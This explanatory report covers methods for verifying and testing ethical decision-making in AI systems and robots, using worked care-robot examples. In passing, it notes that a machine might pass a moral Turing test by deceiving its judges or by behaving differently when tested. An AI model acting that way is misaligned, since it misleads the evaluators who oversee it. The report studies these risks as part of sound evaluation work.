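*Formal Raising* (2026) proposes verifying ethical properties throughout an AI system's development. It builds on work by Dennis and colleagues, Ghosh and Smith, and Priya and Rao, whose logic for duties covers behaviour over time.

Another approach is to use a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions logically from axioms. It does not have to visit every state, so it can handle systems with infinitely many states, but people often have to guide the proof. Ghosh and Smith mention a 2014 project that translated rules about duties into a form that theorem provers could use. Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues developed a logic for expressing several ethical theories and applied it to a robot that guards a prisoner of war. If the prisoner attacks, the robot's goal of defending itself may conflict with its duties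 towards him. Bringsjord and colleagues argue that the robot's basic software should detect such conflicts in advance.

Kant's ethics also interests logicians because it offers a procedure for judging actions. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) turns Kant's universal law test, which checks whether everyone could act on the same principle, into a formal logic. The logic takes account of the agent's purpose and does not need a list of moral rules. Olson demonstrates it on three cases from Kantian ethics. The logic does need enough background knowledge about the world to reach its verdicts. If that knowledge included a false claim about what would happen if everybody lied, a valid derivation could still end in the wrong verdict.

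### Agents that learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. The result is often a neural network with no ethical rules in it, so an engineer cannot prove that it follows any. Dennis and Fisher think that current methods may not be able to formally verify purely learned ethical behaviour, and suggest testing and other informal checks instead.

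In a small enough setting, engineers can still apply model checking to the agent's behavior. If a trained care robot can meet only a few thousand situations, they can record its action in each one and search all the runs that could result. They might then prove that it never asks a fourth time, although they would not learn why. Further training could change the robot's actions, so the engineers would have to repeat the search.

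Another option is to keep the moral reasoning separate from the learning. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes an agent with an ethics module that reasons explicitly about what the agent ought to do. The design is partly a response to the way rewards for outcomes tend to favour consequentialism, the view that only consequences make an action right or wrong. Engineers could check the module's reasoning much as they check the aircraft's policy, but they would still need other evidence that the learned parts of the agent do what the module requires.

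### What the proofs leave out

A proof about a model can be correct even if the model is a poor guide to the real machine. The 2015 study by Dennis and colleagues makes an unusually direct comparison possible, because it modelled an earlier experiment with small robots. In both, a robot tries to keep two "humans" from falling into a hole:

| Result | Model | Robot experiment |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human saved | 100% | About 58% |
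| Both humans saved | About 28% | 9% |

The model placed everything on a grid of 25 squares and let the robot reach any of them in a single step. Dennis and colleagues blame this crude environment for most of the difference. The humans also moved differently in the two versions.

A separate proof covered a property that did not depend on the grid. The robot's governor had four unnamed actions, each of which could have any combination of four bad outcomes, which makes 16⁴ = 65,536 cases. In every case, if the governor selected an action that it predicted would let a human fall, all the other actions had the same predicted outcome. This is a much stronger result, but it does not show how often people will fall.

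The Asimov governor ran in Python, but AJPF checks Java, so Bremner and colleagues wrote software to translate the relevant parts. If the translation contained an error, a proof about the Java version might not hold for the robot. For full assurance, they recommend a checker that works directly on the Python code.

Even a perfect translation does not check the robot's information, which may be wrong, as it was when the care robot classed the missed dose as harmless. The 2016 journal version of the aircraft study, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, claims only that the agent picks the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs".

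This is a serious limitation because the published examples mostly avoid the hard part. In the 2013 study, the researchers used a stand-in for the planner and wrote and labelled its plans themselves. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, a survey by Dennis and Fisher (2018), found that the ethical reasoning systems in case studies either used very simple methods to interpret a situation or were given the relevant facts.

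Labels can also be too coarse. The aircraft's policy accounts for whether a plan violates a principle but not how badly, so scratching a fence and cutting power to a town both count as damage to property. The governor in the 2015 study looked only one action ahead, so it could choose a harmless action that left only harmful ones afterwards.

Adding such details makes the search larger and can quickly make it impractical. In the Asimov study, the search time jumped from one minute to three days. One remedy is to simplify the inputs. Bremner and colleagues replaced numerical scores with "better", "worse" and "equal", partly because arbitrary numbers could make the search endless. Another is to assume that some inputs never occur, as they did with circular comparisons.

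Engineers can check such assumptions while the robot is working. Bremner and colleagues describe a monitor that checks for situations the proof excluded and can react to them. For the care robot, it could call a nurse and stop the robot from acting on its own. Such a monitor is a sensible precaution whenever a proof depends on assumptions about the ward.

Bremner and colleagues suggest using machine learning to generate better plans. Their proofs about the governor would mostly still hold, because they do not depend on where the plans come from. But the governor can choose only from the plans it receives. If a learned planner never generates a plan to land in the empty field, the aircraft may land on the road, even though its program correctly chooses the best plan on the list.

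## Comparing the system's rules and verdicts with the referent

A robot can follow its rules perfectly and still do something that no nurse would. To find out whether it does, engineers compare it with the referent in two stages. Static validation checks whether the robot has every factor and rule that the experts included in the referent. Dynamic validation checks whether the robot reaches the conclusion that the experts expected for a particular patient.

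### Static validation

Dyoub and Lisi statically validate the robot's Petri net. They note which factor, risk level or action each place stands for and compare these lists with the experts' lists. Some of the robot's rules may lack a condition if it has fewer factors than the referent, or a conclusion if it has fewer actions. They also check whether the net contains each of the experts' rules.

This comparison shows that the designers left out a factor, the long-term consequences of a missed dose, and the version of the "ask again later" rule that uses it. Dyoub and Lisi name only this rule as missing, but the robot's rule for accepting a refusal also lacked the experts' condition about those consequences.

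The designers therefore had to replace the old rule for accepting as well as add what was missing. If they had kept the old rule, a patient with a low immediate risk but serious long-term consequences would have triggered both "accept" and "ask again later". The revised net appears to avoid this contradiction. It has 14 transitions, the same number that the experts' rules produce when normalized, and keeping the old rule would have made 15.

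To see how much the omission mattered, one can work through every combination by hand. Three factors with three levels each give 27 combinations:

| Action | Combinations under the original rules | Combinations under the experts' rules |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | 12 | 4 |
| Ask again later | 6 | 14 |
| Ask again now | 9 | 9 |

The verdict changes in eight of the 27 combinations, always from accepting the refusal to asking again later. Some combinations are probably much more common than others, so the share of patients who would be treated differently may differ from eight in 27. Each combination still leads to exactly one action, so the revision has not introduced a gap or a contradiction.

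The procedure compares the number of factors, which can match even when the factors themselves differ. If the original robot had also considered the patient's age, it would have had three factors, as the referent does, and comparing the counts would not have revealed that long-term consequences were missing. Engineers should compare the factors by name.

The other weakness is that the procedure checks only for factors the robot lacks. Suppose the robot considered everything the experts wanted and also whether the patient had private insurance. The experts might object to that more strongly than to a missing factor, so the comparison should also check for factors that the robot considers but the experts do not.

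### Two numerical tests

For dynamic validation, Dyoub and Lisi ran the experts' two worked cases on the revised rules. They again multiplied the degree of a rule's weakest joint condition by the rule's certainty factor.

In the first case, severity is high to degree 0.9, mental condition is bad to degree 0.8, and the finding of high risk must be stronger than 0.70. The relevant rule has a certainty factor of 0.90:

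min(0.9, 0.8) × 0.90 = 0.72

The robot passes, though not by much.

In the second case, severity is medium to degree 0.9, mental condition is good to degree 0.8 and long-term consequences are medium to degree 0.8. The experts expect "ask again later" with a strength above 0.70. This takes two rules, each with a certainty factor of 0.80:

- Low risk: min(0.9, 0.8) × 0.80 = 0.64
- Ask again later: min(0.64, 0.8) × 0.80 = 0.512

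Dyoub and Lisi report 0.64 as the final result because they leave out the last rule's certainty factor, but the robot fails with or without it. They conclude that the model contains semantic errors that need correcting.

The numbers point to a more specific problem. Suppose a patient fits the conditions for an action perfectly, so that every relevant input has a degree of 1. The strength of that action is then as high as it can ever be:

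| Action | Strongest route | Highest possible strength | Can it exceed 0.70? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | 0.80 × 0.70 | 0.56 | No |
| Ask again later | 0.80 × 0.80 | 0.64 | No |
| Ask again now | 0.90 × 0.95 | 0.855 | Yes |

Only the most insistent action can pass. The second test would have failed for any patient, so the certainty factors caused the failure, not the details of the case.

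Those certainty factors came from the experts. After the static revision, the robot has the same six rules and factors as the referent, so the second test checks the referent's rules against the referent's own worked case. The test fails because those rules cannot produce the result given in the worked case. Matching the robot more closely to the experts will therefore not help.

The robot's choice in this case may be correct. If the inputs the experts did not mention are zero, "ask again later" is the only action with any support, so a robot that took the best-supported action would do what the experts wanted and still fail their test.

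### Repairing the test

A fixed threshold works badly for this kind of reasoning because each rule in the chain weakens the conclusion. The first test stops at the level of risk, after one rule. If it had continued to the action, the strength of "ask again now" would have been 0.72 × 0.95 = 0.684, and the robot would have failed that test too.

The designers could raise the certainty factors. To pass the second test, the product of the two factors must exceed 0.875, so both could be set to 0.94. Raising only one would not be enough, since even a factor of 1 would leave the strength at 0.64. But a certainty factor is supposed to represent the experts' confidence in a rule, so raising it when their confidence has not increased just makes the test easier to pass.

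The experts could also lower the threshold for conclusions that take two steps. The second case would pass at a threshold of 0.50, but they would need a reason for choosing 0.50 other than the robot's score of 0.512.

It would be more useful to test whether the expected action has more support than the others, since the hospital mainly cares about what the robot does. This kind of test can also reveal a problem that the experts' two cases miss. Consider a patient whose mental condition is fully bad and whose long-term consequences are fully low. The severity of her illness is on the border, low to degree 0.55 and medium to degree 0.45. The two competing actions have these strengths:

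- Accept the refusal: 0.55 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.308
- Ask again now: 0.45 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.385

A robot that takes the best-supported action will ask her again immediately, although her illness is closer to low severity than to medium. It will accept her refusal only if the degree of low severity is above about 0.6. Nothing in the referent suggests that the experts chose this outcome, though they might defend it as caution, since a missed dose could be worse than an unwelcome question. It results from their greater confidence in one set of rules than in another, and confidence in a rule is not in itself a reason to give its action priority.

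The two tests also don't examine the gentlest action, accepting a refusal. One test results in a level of risk and the other in "ask again later", so a robot that never accepted a refusal would do just as well on both. The experts should at least supply a case for each action, including some where the choice between actions is close.

### What the robot and the referent both leave out

Neither the robot nor the referent has a factor for the patient's autonomy, although respect for it is one of the three duties involved. Severity, mental condition and long-term consequences are all used to judge harm.

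Suppose two patients have the same scores on all three factors. One has discussed the drug's side effects with her doctor and decided to stop taking it. The other waves the robot away because she is watching television. Most nurses would probably treat these refusals differently, but both the robot and the experts' rules must treat them alike.

Neither form of validation can detect this. Static validation finds no difference because autonomy is missing from both lists. Dynamic validation finds none because the experts stated their expected results in terms of the same three factors.

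The robot arguably respects autonomy, since it assumes a competent patient and can accept her refusal. But on that reading, autonomy counts for the same amount in every case, and a reviewer who thinks it counts for too little cannot correct this by changing a number.

There are two fairly easy ways to look for such omissions. One is to ask which factor represents each duty named in the original dilemma. The risk factors represent nonmaleficence and beneficence, but no factor represents autonomy. The other way is to describe patients to the nurses in ordinary language and record their verdicts before anyone converts the descriptions into scores. If the nurses accept one patient's refusal and question another's, but the two patients have identical scores, the scores omit something that matters to the nurses.

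### Why the test needs new cases

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) builds this second method into its computer program, which learns a principle from pairs of actions. The program starts without a list of relevant features. An ethicist enters cases, says which action is better in each and scores the features that explain why. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction. Unless one of the verdicts was a mistake, the ethicist has to add a feature or use a finer scale for an existing one.

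One example is a car that can take control from its driver. The ethicist scores each option on preventing a collision, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. The program subtracts one option's scores from the other's. When a driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, taking control scores two points higher on staying in lane and two points lower on respecting autonomy. The ethicist judges that the car should take control.

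After four cases, the program had learned that one option is better than the other if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- It is at least one point better at staying in lane.
- It is at least one point better at preventing a collision.
- It is at most one point worse on staying in lane, at most one point worse on autonomy and at most three points worse on preventing imminent harm.

This principle agrees with all four judgements, as it must, because the program keeps adjusting until it fits every case it has. Anderson and Anderson also describe two further cases. Applying the four-case principle to them by hand gives a very different result:

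| Case | Ethicist's judgement | Four-case principle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave driver in control | Leave driver in control |
| 2. Driver drifts in and out of lane | Take control | Take control |
| 3. Driver speeds to take a passenger to hospital | Leave driver in control | Leave driver in control |
| 4. Driver brakes for a hay bale with a vehicle close behind | Take control | Take control |
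| 5. Driver greatly exceeds the speed limit without an apparent excuse | Take control | Leave driver in control |
| 6. Driver is about to hit a person and has not braked | Take control | Leave driver in control |

In the last case, taking control is two points better at preventing harm and two points worse for autonomy, with no difference on the other features. Taking control meets none of the three conditions. Leaving the driver in control meets the third, because it is only two points worse on harm. Under this principle, the driver would therefore stay in control and the car would hit someone, even though the principle gave the correct verdict on four cases.

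Adding the last two cases to the training set would force the program to correct the principle, but the corrected principle might fail on a seventh case. A system's agreement with the cases used to build it is therefore very weak evidence that it will handle other cases correctly. Dynamic validation needs cases that neither the designers nor the learning program has used.

The ethical Turing test, which compares a machine's choices with those of ethicists, can supply that evidence. Anderson and Anderson report using such a test to verify the principles GenEth had learned in several domains. In this report's terms, that is validation, because it compares the principles with human judgement rather than a stated requirement.

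Anderson and Anderson think machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. They expect agreement to be common in the areas where autonomous systems are likely to work, partly because people agree more readily about how machines should treat us than about how we should treat one another. If they are right, the test covers most of the cases that matter. But it depends on the machine recognizing contested cases, which is a separate ability that also needs testing.

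Counting matching answers can also miss a serious pattern in the mismatches. If the care robot agrees with a panel of nurses on 90 of 100 refusals, the other ten might be five patients it questioned too soon and five it left alone too readily. They might instead all be patients whose refusals the nurses would have accepted, which is the error one would expect from the robot's certainty factors. The score is 90% either way, but in the second case the robot is consistently biased against accepting refusals, and a hospital choosing between two such robots would want to know that.

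Ninety matches between the system's verdicts and the nurses' is about as good as anyone could expect if the nurses agree with each other on only 85 cases, but disappointing if they agree on 99.

### The moral Turing test

The ethical Turing test takes its name from the Turing test, a game Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. In the game, a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person through written conversation. In 2000 Allen, Varner and Zinser considered a version limited to morality. A machine passes this moral Turing test if people who question it about moral matters cannot reliably tell it from a human.

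They also described a comparative version, in which judges see how a human and a machine behaved and decide which was less moral. The machine passes if the judges do not pick it more often than the human. In this version, unlike the original, a machine cannot fail by being noticeably better than people.

GPT-4, an OpenAI language model released in 2023, seems to have passed the comparative test but failed the original one. Aharoni and Fernandes (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed nearly 300 US adults explanations of why certain actions were right or wrong. There were ten pairs, each with one explanation by a human and one by GPT-4, according to PsyPost's *AI generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers study finds*. Before they knew that a machine was involved, the participants rated GPT-4's explanations higher on almost every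 measure, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. But when the researchers asked them to identify the source of each explanation, they did better than chance, possibly because GPT-4's answers seemed too good.

Such a result depends heavily on which people the model is compared with. The researchers wanted to compare GPT-4 with a typical college-educated American, and a hospital would expect more than that from a nurse. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice* (2023), a Wharton study, set a higher standard by comparing GPT-4's advice on ethical dilemmas with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Online participants, business students and a panel of academics and clergy found the two equally useful on average. When they had to choose, the online participants slightly favoured GPT-4, and the other two groups had no preference.

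These ratings measure readers' impressions of an answer, not whether it is right. Two advisers can recommend opposite actions and both be useful, because each helps the reader think the problem through. Readers may also give higher ratings to fluent writing.

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, give a good reason to test whether a model's judgements match people's separately from whether people prefer them. They collected responses to moral scenarios from people and language models and compared the judgements. Both groups tended to reject utilitarian solutions to difficult dilemmas, but the models' judgements depended more on whether a scenario was framed in personal terms. Yet when 230 participants read the responses, they preferred the models' assessments. Those preferences alone would not have revealed the difference in judgement.

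The participants were also less likely to agree with a judgement if they believed a machine had written it, and subtle differences in wording affected their guesses about who wrote it and their agreement. So if a hospital asks nurses to rate the robot's decisions, it should mix them with decisions by human staff, hide the source and write them all in the same plain form, such as "accepted the refusal" or "asked again after two hours".

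All three studies tested models from 2023 or 2024, so they are a poor guide to how newer models would score, but the difficulty of interpreting the ratings remains. Aharoni and Fernandes worry that people may uncritically accept harmful moral guidance from a machine whose answers they find superior, and a more persuasive model would increase that risk.

### Is imitation the right target?

Arnold and Scheutz argued in 2016 that the moral Turing test is wrong in principle because it rewards imitation. A machine might pass by deceiving its judges or by giving acceptable answers based on poor reasoning. A machine capable of behaving better than people would have to hide this to avoid being identified. They proposed verification instead, by which they meant designing systems with transparent and accountable reasoning, so that engineers can reliably predict how the systems will act.

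Thomas and Hussain (2023) share part of this criticism in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*. They object that the test measures how well a machine talks about morality, when morality is mainly about how the machine acts. A care robot could explain thoughtfully why patients have a right to refuse treatment and then, when a patient refuses, ask again every minute.

Bohn (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, defends it as a sufficiency test, meaning that a machine that passes counts as acting morally, but one that fails may be acting morally too. The machine that fails by being too good is therefore no objection to the test. The machine that passes by deception still seems to be a counterexample, so a defender of the test has to argue either that it would eventually give itself away or that consistently moral behaviour is all that acting morally requires. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot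 responded to Bohn in 2024, and he replied in *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025).

The critics seem right about imitation, but their objection applies less to the ethical Turing test. That test measures whether a machine chose the action that ethicists prefer, not whether it can pass as human, so a machine gains nothing by imitating human hesitation or mistakes. A system can still pass with poor reasoning, as the four-case principle shows, or by behaving differently when it is being tested.

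Transparent reasoning also cannot replace the comparison with human judgement, as the case of the smart home that refused to evacuate showed. Inspectors can read all of the care robot's rules, but they still have to ask nurses whether they would want a patient with medium severity and a bad mental condition to be asked again immediately.

The hospital can meet Thomas and Hussain's objection by having the nurses judge what the robot does as well as what it says. Actors could play patients who refuse their pills for various reasons, some of them several times in a row, while the robot responds as it would on the ward. The nurses would then judge a record of each whole encounter. This would reveal a robot that keeps asking after repeated refusals, a fault the nurses could miss if they judged each decision separately, because each request looks reasonable on its own.

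## Choosing test cases and counting how many are needed

Actors can stage only a limited number of refusals, so the hospital has to decide which ones to stage and how many the robot must handle well before anyone relies on it.

### Why famous dilemmas make a poor test set

Trolley problems are an obvious source of tests. Driverless cars might face something like them, though a care robot may never do so. *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues that even unlikely collisions will happen once enough cars are on the road, which is a good reason to include a few such cases. Tests also need to cover routine driving, because a car could do well on every trolley problem and still block ambulances every day.

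The right answers to famous dilemmas are contested, so testers often can't say which answer would be a failure. Because the dilemmas are famous, designers can prepare a system for them, and a language model has probably been trained on many discussions of them, so a good answer may show only familiarity with the dilemma.

Easy cases make useful tests because a machine has no common sense unless somebody supplies it. Charisi and colleagues mention a problem called "Cake or Death", in which an agent is unsure whether it is ethical to kill people or to bake them a cake. A philosopher would find this easy, but a machine might not. Failures on easy cases are also hard to dispute, such as when a care robot keeps offering a pill to a patient who is choking.

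Testers can also turn a contested dilemma into an easy case by adding a fact that settles it. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) describes an AI agent that detects a chemical leak at an industrial plant. The agent has been told to wait for a legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will cause harm, so both waiting and intervening are defensible. If the manager then gives permission to intervene, everyone concerned wants the same thing and nobody forbids it. An agent that still waits has failed by almost any standard. Libert and colleagues concede that people could dispute who counts as a legitimate authority.

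### Ways to choose cases

The simplest approach is to choose cases that make every rule apply at least once. The nine combinations of severity and mental condition do this for the care robot's original rules. Such tests can reveal that the program applies a rule incorrectly, but not that a rule is missing.

Testers can also cover combinations of morally relevant factors. With the experts' third factor, the long-term consequences of a missed dose, there are three factors with three levels each, which makes 27 combinations. Pairwise testing needs only nine well-chosen tests to include every pair of values, such as low severity with serious consequences, at least once.

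Pairwise testing would have caught the designers' failure to consider long-term consequences, because any pairwise set must include a patient with low severity and serious long-term consequences. The experts want the robot to ask this patient again later, but the original robot accepts her refusal. A fault that appears only when three factors take particular values could still go undetected, since nine tests leave 18 combinations untried.

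Boundary cases are worth adding because software can change its answer abruptly. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that software failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from an excess of some identifiable stress. A bridge that holds a heavy lorry will hold a light one, but a robot that handles the mildest and the most serious cases correctly may fail on cases in between. For the rule about repeated refusals, testers should try the second, third and fourth refusals, and a third refusal just before and just after the hour ends.

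None of these methods reflects how often a situation occurs. To account for this, the hospital could replay a random sample of refusals from its records. The sample has to come from the ward where the robot will work, because a program's reliability depends on the tasks its users give it.

Some methods search for cases likely to reveal faults. *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that learns stakeholders' preferences and uses them to propose the next test. In two applications, it generated up to twice as many optimal test candidates as the methods it was compared with and covered 1.25 times as much of the space of possible scenarios. This is a good way to find faults, but because such a program is designed to find unusual cases, a robot that fails 30% of its tests probably won't fail at the same rate on the ward. A hospital needs one set of cases for finding faults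 and another for estimating how often they will occur.

### Four tests in place of eight

Aviation engineers use modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) to measure precisely how thoroughly tests exercise a rule with several conditions. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains it for DO-178B, a set of guidelines for aircraft software that required MC/DC only at the most critical level. Lecture notes from KAIST, a South Korean university, list it as a standard requirement under the later edition, DO-178C, as well.

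To achieve MC/DC, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself while the others stay the same. Suppose the care robot may tell a patient's daughter about a refusal in these circumstances:

`consented or (emergency and unableToAnswer)`

Three conditions that can each be true or false give 2³ = 8 combinations. Four of them are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | Patient has consented | Emergency | Patient unable to answer | Tell the daughter? |
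|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether there is an emergency, tests 1 and 3 only in whether the patient is able to answer, and tests 3 and 4 only in her consent. The two tests in each pair have different results.

A rule with *n* conditions generally needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC and 2ⁿ to cover every combination. Hayhurst and colleagues report that the software of five aircraft systems contained two expressions with 36 or more conditions. For 36 independent conditions, MC/DC could take as few as 37 tests. Trying every combination at 100 tests per second would take almost 22 years.

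The four tests can still miss a mistake. Suppose the programmer put the brackets in the wrong place:

`emergency and (consented or unableToAnswer)`

This faulty program passes all four tests, and the tests achieve full MC/DC on it as well. But when a patient has agreed that her daughter may know and there is no emergency, the robot will refuse to tell the daughter. The tests would have caught this if test 4 had used a patient who had consented and was unable to answer, but was not in an emergency.

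For a rule this short, the hospital should run all eight combinations. NASA's software guidance treats MC/DC as a substitute for testing every combination when that is impractical, and suggests first rewriting the requirement to avoid complicated conditions.

Even eight tests would not reveal a missing condition. If the patient has quarrelled with her daughter and asked the staff to tell the daughter nothing, a rule that has no condition for that request will ignore it in every test. Hayhurst and colleagues warn that tests written from the code cannot find requirements that the code leaves out. In avionics, engineers therefore write tests from the requirements and then use coverage to see which parts of the code those tests missed. Coverage also can't show that the requirement is morally right, or that the robot can distinguish a patient who is unable to answer from one who is ignoring the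 robot.

### Deriving verdicts from an ethical theory

The table's last column came from the rule itself. Without a rule, testers need another test oracle, meaning a way to determine whether the system's answer is right. Nurses can judge a few hundred cases, but not a million.

*On Testing Ethical Autonomous Decision-Making*, by Akintunde, Brandão, Mohammad Reza Mousavi and colleagues at King's College London, proposes automating most of the judging. Stakeholders or testers first choose an ethical theory and express it as a formal model. One program uses this model to generate tests, and another compares the system's behaviour with the model to decide whether it passes each test. The stakeholders then review some of the passes and failures. If they disagree with a verdict, a learning program adjusts the ethical model and the process starts again.

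For a duty-based theory, the model gives each action a value, and the system passes if its action is close enough to the best one available:

`value(ideal action) − value(actual action) ≤ ε`

In Akintunde and colleagues' example, a driverless car gets a value of −1 for failing to give way to an ambulance, −0.5 for damaging another car and −2 for hitting a person. Suppose the car can give way only by scraping a parked vehicle. Scraping the vehicle is the ideal action, with a value of −0.5, so a car that blocks the ambulance falls short by 0.5 and fails if the tolerance, ε, is 0.25. If the car could give way only by hitting a pedestrian, blocking the ambulance would be ideal and a car that did so would pass.

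Setting the tolerance is a moral choice, because at 0.5 a car that delayed an ambulance to avoid a scratch would pass.

For consequentialism, the model adds up the effects of a whole sequence of actions on everyone involved. For virtue ethics, it compares the system with a "robotic saint", a set of exemplary behaviours. Each of the system's behaviours should resemble one of the saint's, and each of the saint's should have a counterpart in the system. The printed formula states the first condition twice and omits the second, so a robot that did nothing but repeat one of the saint's good deeds would pass.

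The process ends when the stakeholders no longer object to any verdict. They then accept the oracle's judgement of the tests they saw, though the system may still fail some of those tests. Akintunde and colleagues do not try to settle disagreements. Each group could develop its own ethical model and use the tests to argue its case to the other groups, which would be especially useful for patients and other people with little say in the design.

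Akintunde and colleagues present this as an initial proposal and report no results. Using the same model to produce both the tests and the verdicts is a risk. If the model leaves out a patient's reasons for refusing, the generator has no basis for varying them and the analyser has no basis for flagging a robot that ignores them. The stakeholders might notice the omission, but only if the cases they review describe patients in enough detail.

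### Changing one detail at a time

In metamorphic testing, the tester runs two related cases and checks whether their answers have the expected relationship, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct answer to either case. *Metamorphic Debugging for Accountable Software* (2024) applies the method to tax software, where finding the correct answer for each taxpayer requires accounting, legal and ethical expertise. It bases the expected relationships on the legal principle that similar cases should get similar rulings.

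A morally irrelevant change to a case should not change the verdict, but some relevant changes should. For example, a care robot should respond to a patient's refusal of medication in the same way if only her surname is different. Its response should probably change if she refuses because the last dose made her vomit rather than because she is watching television.

The care robot passes the surname test automatically because it has no information about surnames. It fails the second test whenever the two patients have the same scores, because its factors don't include patients' reasons. A tester can find this fault without deciding what the robot ought to do for either patient.

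Some changes to a test case should move the verdict in only one direction. Libert and colleagues describe a sales agent dealing with a confused elderly customer who has already declined an upgrade because of her budget. They raise the price in five steps, from a trivial fee to half her monthly pension. The agent may recommend the upgrade at every price, at none, or only up to some price. But if it stops recommending the upgrade at a moderate price and starts again at a very high one, something is wrong, regardless of one's views on the ethics of selling.

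Tang and colleagues use four relations to test driverless cars in unavoidable collisions:

- Changing a pedestrian's age, sex or skin tone should not change what the car does.
- The car should be less likely to hit a human than an animal.
- If one lane has fewer people than the other, casualties should not exceed the number in the emptier lane.
- The car should be more likely to hit pedestrians who are breaking traffic rules than pedestrians who are obeying them.

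They ran a commercial simulator's built-in driving system at speeds such as 100 km/h so that it could not stop in time. In one scene it hit a pedestrian instead of a boar. In another, with a woman ahead and a girl in the left lane, it tended to hit the girl.

The boar result violates the second relation, but it doesn't show that the system ranks the boar above the pedestrian. The system may have failed to recognize the pedestrian, or it may not compare victims at all. Tang and colleagues leave the cause to later analysis. The result for the girl needs another test with the two pedestrians' positions swapped, because the car may simply tend to steer left.

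These relations also contain moral judgements, and the fourth relation is the most doubtful. Tang and colleagues support it with a survey in which 86% of respondents chose to hit a girl crossing on red rather than an elderly woman crossing on green. But the pedestrians differ in age as well as in whether they obeyed the signal. Even if most people do favour law-abiding pedestrians, it doesn't follow that a car should be more willing to hit a child who has run into the road.

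Making even a trivial change to a test case requires judgement. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes instructions for rewriting a dilemma by altering one irrelevant detail, such as the weather or a minor hobby, without changing relationships, intentions or outcomes. It also lists the time of day as irrelevant. That may be true of most of its dilemmas, but for a care robot, the time may determine whether a dose is late or a patient is asleep. A nurse should therefore check the altered cases before anyone counts a changed verdict as a failure.

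A system can pass all such tests and still be consistently wrong. For example, a robot that forced pills on every patient would pass a test that changes only the patient's surname. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) applies the method to 1,000 cases and describes it as better at detecting failures than at certifying success. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) likewise measures consistency separately from validity. Metamorphic tests can reject a bad system with little effort, but the comparison with the nurses is still needed before accepting a good one.

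### How many passes are enough

Suppose the robot handles every test case correctly. If its true failure rate is *p*, and the cases are independent and drawn at random from expected use, the chance that it passes all *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, the hospital needs enough cases to bring this chance down to 5%:

`n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)`

For a failure rate of 1 in 100, this gives 299 cases. A robot that failed at least that often would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. The table adds the time needed for a nurse to judge the cases at two minutes each, which is an assumption:

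| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed, with no failures | Nurse's time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 100 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1,000 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | 100,000 hours |

A single failure raises the first requirement from 299 cases to 473. After repairing the robot, testers should restart the count rather than rerun the failed case and keep the other passes. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to gain confidence in it seems to be a long run without failures. The new count should preferably use new cases, because the old ones may have influenced the repair.

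Most studies that compare a system with experts are much smaller and find some disagreement. Take the invented robot that agrees with a panel of nurses on 90 of 100 refusals. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion, is:

`[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)`

If the robot matches the nurses in 90 of 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its agreement rate runs from about 83% to 94%. If the nurses agree with each other 85% of the time, this study cannot establish whether the robot agrees with them more or less often than they agree with each other. With 18 matches out of 20, the score would still be 90%, but the interval would run from about 70% to 97%.

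### Why testing alone cannot show extreme reliability

If robots in many hospitals make a million decisions a year, even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means about 100 failures. Aviation regulators face the same problem on a larger scale and ask for far lower rates.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test for very rare failures. If a system is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. On average, a single copy would have to run for more than a million years before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

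Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a run without failures. An observer with no prior view who sees the software run perfectly for 1,000 hours should give it only a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000. Anyone who expects a million hours without failure after testing for 1,000 must have expected nearly that much before the test. Evidence from proofs or a good development process can strengthen that belief, but in 1993 they thought even the combined evidence fell well short of the most extreme requirements.

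Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs. These can be much easier to test, because a computer can run through years of their work quickly. If each test took a tenth of a second, a system with one input a day would need 1.32 years of testing to meet the same requirement, instead of a million. This exception seems at first to help the care robot, which might face only a few refusals a day.

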